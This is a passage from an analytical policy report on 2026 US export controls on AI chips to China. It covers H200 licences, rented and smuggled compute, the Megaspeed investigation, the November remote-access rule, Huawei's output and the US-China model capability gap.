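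The records marked all of these chips "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling the quantity "trivial". BIS was still approving buyers, and Forkast reports that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE was among those newly cleared for H200s.

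The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import about 10,000 H200s each under case-by-case licences. James reports that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing steered these to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border but counts as part of China under US export rules. Engineers on the mainland could use the chips there over a network, so Chinese companies would get some of the computing power while Chinese chipmakers kept their protected home market.

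Lutnick had said in May that Beijing was not letting companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in Chinese ones. This probably explains most of it, since Beijing drafted a plan in June for $295 billion of domestic AI data centres. The American terms probably also discouraged purchases, because Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about backdoors the previous summer and H200s now had to pass through an American laboratory before reaching China.

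Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 120,000 chips, and the 25% tariff on them would have raised up to $600 million. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

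The same article cites an earlier Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia is unlikely to have sold that many under these licences. At the same assumed price, they would be worth at least $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales. According to the EconoTimes list, at least 300,000 of the chips approved by May were AMD's, which leaves at most 580,000 for Nvidia. Nvidia or its distributors may have been holding unsold stock, or the estimate may be too high.

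### Objections and replies

The first critics objected on national security grounds. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under President Obama, told Reuters that it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee, predicted that China would use the chips for its military and for surveillance, copy them, and then try to put Nvidia out of business.

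At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January, lawmakers and witnesses rejected the idea that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that the sales could greatly help China's AI industry and military (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). The first point weakens one argument for the sales, because Washington had less reason to compete with Huawei for Chinese customers if Huawei was not close to matching Nvidia.

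On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to restrict AI chip exports to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. The Senate Armed Services Committee later added it to the annual defence bill. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the president wanted.

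Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip. He pointed out that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list.

On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) objected that BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. It also alleged that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales.

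BIS replied that the records showed its openness with Congress, and that the January rule had added "significant" security requirements. Nvidia said that its "limited shipments" were legal and authorised. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no more. He added that the government had curtailed remote access. It had done so that week, after the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms.

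None of them explained why BIS considered Alibaba and Tencent safe customers. The January rule excludes "military end users" as the export regulations define them, and the Pentagon's list is separate from that definition, so BIS could approve both companies without breaking its own rule. But the conditions made those companies responsible for preventing the Chinese military from using the chips.

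## Chinese use of US chips outside China, and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies did not have to wait for H200s to reach Shenzhen, because they could use American chips in other countries over a network. This is the weak point of the location premise, that controlling where chips are shipped controls who uses them. Chinese companies have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power from data centres abroad, while smugglers have diverted chips into China itself. US law treated these routes very differently:

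| | From October 2022 | From November 2023 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys restricted chips | No licence needed | Licence needed, though sellers were unsure from May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence needed |
| Chinese company rents restricted chips abroad | Generally legal | Generally legal | Licence needed above a set amount |
| Someone sends restricted chips to China without a licence | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

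### Foreign subsidiaries

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework for AI Diffusion. The Framework had absorbed the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, so sellers were unsure whether that requirement still applied. A company selling H100s to a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia could conclude that it no longer needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. It reasoned that the requirement predated the Framework, so the promise not to enforce the Framework had never covered it. The argument is sound, but BIS took a year to make it. BIS also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. It probably suspected that Chinese subsidiaries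 had bought a significant number of chips without licences, since it would otherwise have had little need to offer this relief.

The only public estimate of that number is very rough. One anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that it was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026). For example, 200,000 H100s would have about a third more arithmetic capacity than the million H20s that Nvidia is estimated to have sold in 2024.

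Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap "a HUGE problem". He also worried that Chinese subsidiaries could use the gap to order their own chips from TSMC, because BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware suggests that subsidiaries' purchases could explain a 366% rise in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. They could explain part of the rise, but American cloud companies were also building data centres there.

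### Rented computing

BIS addressed the legal status of rented computing years before it restricted AI chips. In 2009 it advised that a company providing computing power over a network was not the "exporter" of what a customer produced with it. In 2014 it added that letting customers use software online was not an export if they could not download it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that BIS based these opinions on particular facts and did not intend them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

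Data-centre companies bought advanced chips for sites in South-East Asia and the Middle East and rented them to Chinese customers who could not have imported them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this was generally legal, although a company could break the law by giving a customer access to controlled technology or by supporting certain prohibited activities.

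Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. BIS gave no figure when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Any estimate would also overlap with the estimate for subsidiaries, since a subsidiary can buy chips abroad and let its parent use them remotely.

Congress tried to give BIS explicit power over rental. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the commerce secretary decides the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.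 BIS would then have to write the actual limits. The bill was still in the Senate when BIS issued its own rule in November.

### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. If the middle estimate is right and the chips were all H100s, they had about 94% of the arithmetic capacity of the H20s sold legally to China that year, and so would have mattered nearly as much for training models.

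The Department of Justice (2026) reported in November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. In the largest known case, from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over an alleged scheme to divert American AI servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. In an earlier case, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

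The think tank's middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in a year would be worth $4.2 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, which is comparable to the sums alleged in the charged cases. Either investigators have found a large share of the trade or the trade is bigger than that estimate. The alleged sums cast some doubt on Dario Amodei's prediction that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Investigators found these cases, but much of the alleged trade in the Super Micro case had already taken place by then.

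Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told senators on 3 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he argued that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it.

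### The Megaspeed investigation

The November rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. Officials suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, which would have been illegal.

The Department of Justice and the Commerce Department jointly described the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November. Commerce began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over and is leading a criminal investigation. It had announced no charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice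 Department* (2026).

Megaspeed denies breaking the law and says its chief executive left in August 2025, according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there. Malaysia is also investigating.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. That would buy 240,000 to 400,000 chips, assuming each costs $30,000 to $50,000, including a share of the server. Even if the $12 billion figure is right, it does not show how many of the chips, if any, went to China.

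Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom some US officials believed to be a Chinese spy. Beijing denies that she was one. Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate him, and the company said an independent investigation would continue, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026). The board acted at President Trump's behest, and the reinstatement angered members of both parties, according to Associated Press' *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (2026). Huang testified that he had never given the former executive confidential information and had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

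The scandal also caused a dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the new rule, describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

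Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, because the rule is 132 pages long and officials are unlikely to have drafted it in the few days after Huang resigned.

BIS uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, in the rule instead of "artificial intelligence", as the administration's official texts now do under Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". An "advanced SI model" in the rule means an advanced AI model, which need not be smarter than people.

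### What the November rule controls

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows that they are going into a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, and companies whose ultimate parent is. BIS counts anything above a combined 12 million TPP as significant. One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is:

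12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

With Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is about 330 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. On 760 H800s, about the number the limit allows, V3's main training would have taken about 146 days instead of 54. A Chinese company can therefore still train a model like V3 on rented chips in about five months without anyone needing a licence.

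The limit is much more effective against larger models. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ training operations at which the Framework would have controlled a model's weights.

A data-centre company could try to stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several sites. BIS therefore adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. This should work fairly well for training, because sites that train one model together have to exchange results. It may work less well for inference, because ten separate sites with 700 H100s each could run copies of the same model without sharing any work.

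The rule also leaves out the H20. It covers the processors in 3A090 and computers that contain them, and the H20 falls below that entry's thresholds. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers without a licence under this rule, although the H20 generates long answers faster than the H100.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on social media and shopping sites, because it did not consider them the same threat. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but officials will find compliance hard to check because recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models.

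Under the new rule, BIS reviews applications to rent chips to Chinese customers case by case, but under existing rules it still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre abroad.

### Data centres with existing Chinese customers

A data centre can take on Chinese customers years after it bought its chips. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer of the chips, so the operator needs a licence even if it took no part in the original export. Operators also cannot avoid the rule by building a few American chips into a mostly foreign system, because BIS removed the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content.

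Data centres that were already providing more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". This threatens their next order of chips more than the chips they already have. That is serious for an operator that has to replace its chips every few years, but an operator that plans to close or switch to Chinese chips may not care.

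### Five more countries

BIS also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add others. The requirement does not apply to buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, as long as the seller reports the transaction. For H100s going to a data centre in Malaysia, the rules changed as follows:

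| Buyer | Licence needed before? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | Not in practice | Yes |
| Malaysian company renting 1,000 H100s to Tencent | Not in practice | Yes |
| American company with no Chinese customers | Not in practice | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| American company renting 1,000 H100s to Tencent | Not in practice | Yes |

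For the Megaspeed case, this country requirement matters more than the limit on rental, because a company that secretly sends chips to China is already breaking the law and a rule about renting will not stop it. A licence application at least gives officials a chance to examine the buyer before the chips leave. But smugglers can move to a sixth country, and BIS has no national quotas on how many chips arrive there. Instead, it has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

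The exemption for American companies also gives them a commercial advantage. Microsoft can expand in Johor without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

### Could BIS do this without Congress?

Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, had claimed that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote use. He had a reasonable case, because the 2018 export control law gives the president power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. When a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not move and its owner does not change.

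BIS avoided the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental. It has long required licences for goods based on how the buyer will use them, so it has a strong argument when a seller knows before shipping that a data centre will serve Chinese companies. Its argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad, because it must treat a new rental customer as a transfer. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed, but not entirely overturned, its old position on cloud computing.

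Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "significant but contestable". Companies had relied for years on BIS's own advice that renting out computing power was not an export. But they will find it hard to challenge the rule in court, because the 2018 law exempts export controls from most of the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

BIS issued the rule without first taking comments, but companies can submit them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Framework would have let an ordinary buyer import each year without a licence. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

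Congress still has a reason to pass the Act, which would let BIS require a licence when a Chinese company rents chips, even if the chips are in the United States. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Texas appears to fall outside the November rule, because BIS aimed the rule at data centres abroad and moving a chip within the United States is not an export.

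## What the evidence says about chips and the American lead

By late 2026 the United States had several times as much AI computing power as China, but its best public models were only about four to eight months ahead. Supporters of the controls cite the lead in computing power and opponents cite the small gap between models, but these facts conflict less than they seem to.

### Shares of the world's computing power

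Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. The estimate, published in October 2026, uses customs records and counts chips by where they end up, so a chip in Malaysia that serves a customer in Shanghai counts as Malaysian. Customs records are also unreliable. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

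ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts rented and smuggled chips too. It estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, each with the arithmetic capacity of one Nvidia H100, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of the world total of 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%. The world total predates most of Nvidia's 2026 output, so China's share may have fallen since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

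Large clusters are harder to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one known site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. Its estimates for Nvidia were 4.5 million chips in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026.

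Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 800,000 Huawei chips is four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress that June. If Epoch AI is right, Washington was badly underestimating Huawei during the argument over the H20. If all 800,000 chips were 910Cs, they would have about 64% of the memory bandwidth of a million H20s, compared with the 16% that Kessler's figure implies.

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on the memory that Huawei could get for each chip. The last column below shows the number of chips multiplied by each chip's TPP and divided by the H100's TPP of 15,824.

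| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 8,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 12,480 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 8,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expected from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Huawei's share reaches only 6%. About 43% of Huawei's total depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

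The new 950 also has a lower TPP than the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for the 950, and it shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks the reason was yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would be free of defects and 45% of the smaller ones.

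Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms had stored more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 control took effect, and Epoch AI expected them to run out in 2026. The 950PR gets by with memory half as fast as the 910C's, which is tolerable for reading prompts but poor for writing answers. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1% of Nvidia's computing power through 2028. Epoch AI splits that shortfall into two parts:

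| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Combined | about 200× | about 100× |

Chinese memory makers catch up quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. The forecast depends heavily on outside estimates of how fast CXMT, the main Chinese HBM maker, can expand. It also covers only Huawei and Nvidia, so it leaves out other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, as well as the chips Google designs for itself. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, at 3.2% of Nvidia in 2028. None of these corrections is large enough to close the gap.

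### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI models' ability. It found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In data running to December 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Epoch AI also found that the leading score was rising by 14 points a year, so the nine-point gap represents nearly eight months of progress.

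The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, got a similar result for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) ran nine sets of problems in five fields and found V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mostly because they used different tests. On school mathematics competitions, V4 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% or more, so those tests barely distinguish them. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen, and because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. But outsiders can't check the private test, and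 CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS.

Eight months can be a large difference in practice. CAISI put all the results on one scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4, or about 14 times the odds. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

Later Chinese models came closer to American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by a Beijing company, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company, only on hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

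Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new hacking tests. The institute noted that the Anthropic model was not the company's most capable.

| Measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best Chinese against best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
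| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI, open-weight models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking only | October 2026 | 4 months |

Epoch AI likewise found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the best open models are Chinese, though this is not strictly a comparison of countries.

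Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely". The Next Web (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, the voting site, Anthropic's best model led ByteDance's by 1,503 points to 1,464. Arena's scale works like the one used for chess ratings, so users would prefer Anthropic's model about 56% of the time. But casual users rarely set problems hard enough to reveal differences between leading models.

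*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% in October. A percentage of a test score is hard to interpret, since the last few points may be by far the hardest to get. But the other measures also show the gap narrowing. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro placed above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one independent index.

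### The chips behind DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek has moved to Huawei's chips much faster for inference than for training. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western chips. By December 2026, the company was running V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips and had published the code it used, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

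Chinese chips have done worse at training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) said in June that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

That month a Huawei-led team did carry out the later stages of training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The claim comes from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in Huawei's success. The 1,000 chips have about two-fifths of the arithmetic capacity of the cluster that trained V3, and the later stages usually take far less computation than the main run.

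DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training chip for V5 in 2027. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes this as a step from inference to full training, which implies that the main training of V4 did not run on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to a Chinese newspaper that cited unnamed industry sources.

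Analysts disagree about how ready Huawei's software is. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call the system around Huawei's chips "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. Both could be right if the software works well for the few models that DeepSeek's engineers have tuned by hand and badly for everyone else's.

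### What Chinese laboratories say

The clearest testimony still comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the chip bans were the company's problem. Shan and Patel, both outsiders, agree that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

Laboratories have reasons to say they are short of chips, because a shortage excuses a weaker model and helps to justify more investment. Their behavior is better evidence than their statements. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, and few would go to that trouble if computing power were not holding them back.

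Chinese AI firms are also limited by money, despite what Liang said about DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Next Web, citing the Stanford report, puts American private investment in AI at 23 times China's. Chinese firms would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without export controls.

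### Why a large shortage can mean a short delay

The computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls quickly. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 after roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations of training. Two years later, a version of DeepSeek's V3 scored higher, at 137, with a sixth as many operations. The computation required therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

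A follower can also run models with older abilities cheaply. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Better methods let the Chinese developer Moonshot pass the American models of early 2025, but not those of that summer, such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ training operations and a score of 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at the time, came out three months later and scored 145 with about a sixteenth of the training compute.

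A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips translates into time. Suppose better methods make each chip four times as productive every year, which was Dario Amodei's guess, and the leaders' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that new capacity has been growing worldwide. Effective computing power then grows tenfold a year. If a follower has the same methods and a fixed fraction of the leader's chips:

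delay in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's computing power ÷ follower's)

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2× | 3.6 months |
| 4× | 7.2 months |
| 7× | 10.1 months |
| 25× | 16.8 months |

Epoch AI's count of where chips have gone puts the American advantage at about sevenfold, which implies a delay of ten months. The measured gap is somewhat shorter, at four to eight months, as expected if Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and learn from American models. If methods improved more slowly, at the older estimate of 1.68-fold a year from Amodei's team, the same advantage would imply a delay of about 16 months.

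A gap of a few months is therefore weak evidence that chips don't matter. Even a very effective control would give the United States only months of lead in model ability. The shortage matters more for running a finished model, because a seventh of the chips can serve only about a seventh of the users.

### Did the controls cause the gap?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if China had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips since 2022. Chinese developers had stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, so the controls affected them late and only partly. They could also read published research and, in some cases, train on American models' answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on those answers may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on difficult hacking tasks than expected from its other scores. If so, general tests understate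 how far Chinese models trail American ones.

The best argument that the controls slowed China starts with the country's unmet demand for chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. By January 2026, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s, each with the arithmetic capacity of an H100. That order is more than twice Huawei's output for the year. Adding those chips to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate would have multiplied China's computing power by 1.7 and, by the calculation above, cut its delay by nearly three months. Blackwell chips would have cut the delay further.

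In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued on similar grounds that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The Ascend 950 supports the claim about Huawei. Four years after the first rule, Huawei's newest chip can do about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

Two million may be too high, because buyers often order more than they need when supplies are short. A better reply is that Beijing has been blocking most of the H200s that Washington approved. The approvals known by May covered about 880,000 chips, which would have roughly doubled what China got from Huawei in 2026, so much of that year's shortage was China's own choice. That reply does not apply to the years before January 2026, when the United States was refusing to sell the H200 at all.

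Critics can point out that Chinese models did not fall further behind, as they should have if the controls were slowing China more each year. The gap was seven or eight months in 2025 and early 2026, and later in 2026 it was about four to six. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that the difference in computing power would grow greatly with the next clusters, but nearly two years later that difference had not produced a wider gap between public models.

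Defenders reply that the stockpiles were still running down and that smuggling and copying made up some of the shortfall. That is plausible, but they have been giving a version of this answer since R1. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could widen to as much as nine months, which would be only slightly above the average since 2023.

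The claim that the controls backfired rests mainly on Huawei's growth. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose 14-fold, from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023, just before the United States restricted the A800 and H800, to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Before the controls, Chinese companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's software. Now DeepSeek is improving it for free, and Epoch AI thinks each improvement could attract more users, whose problems would then help Huawei improve its next chip.

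Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because Beijing had wanted its own chip industry since 2014. Much of it also depended on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so it reflects gaps in enforcement more than Chinese manufacturing ability. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's 2026 chip production, China gained 880,000 H100-equivalents that year, and if reported orders were anywhere near real demand, it went without far more Nvidia chips than that. So far, the controls have very probably left China with less computing power than it would have had without them.

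The controls might still eventually give China more chips than they took away, if they brought Huawei's growth forward by several years. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its 2026 output. Even that would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

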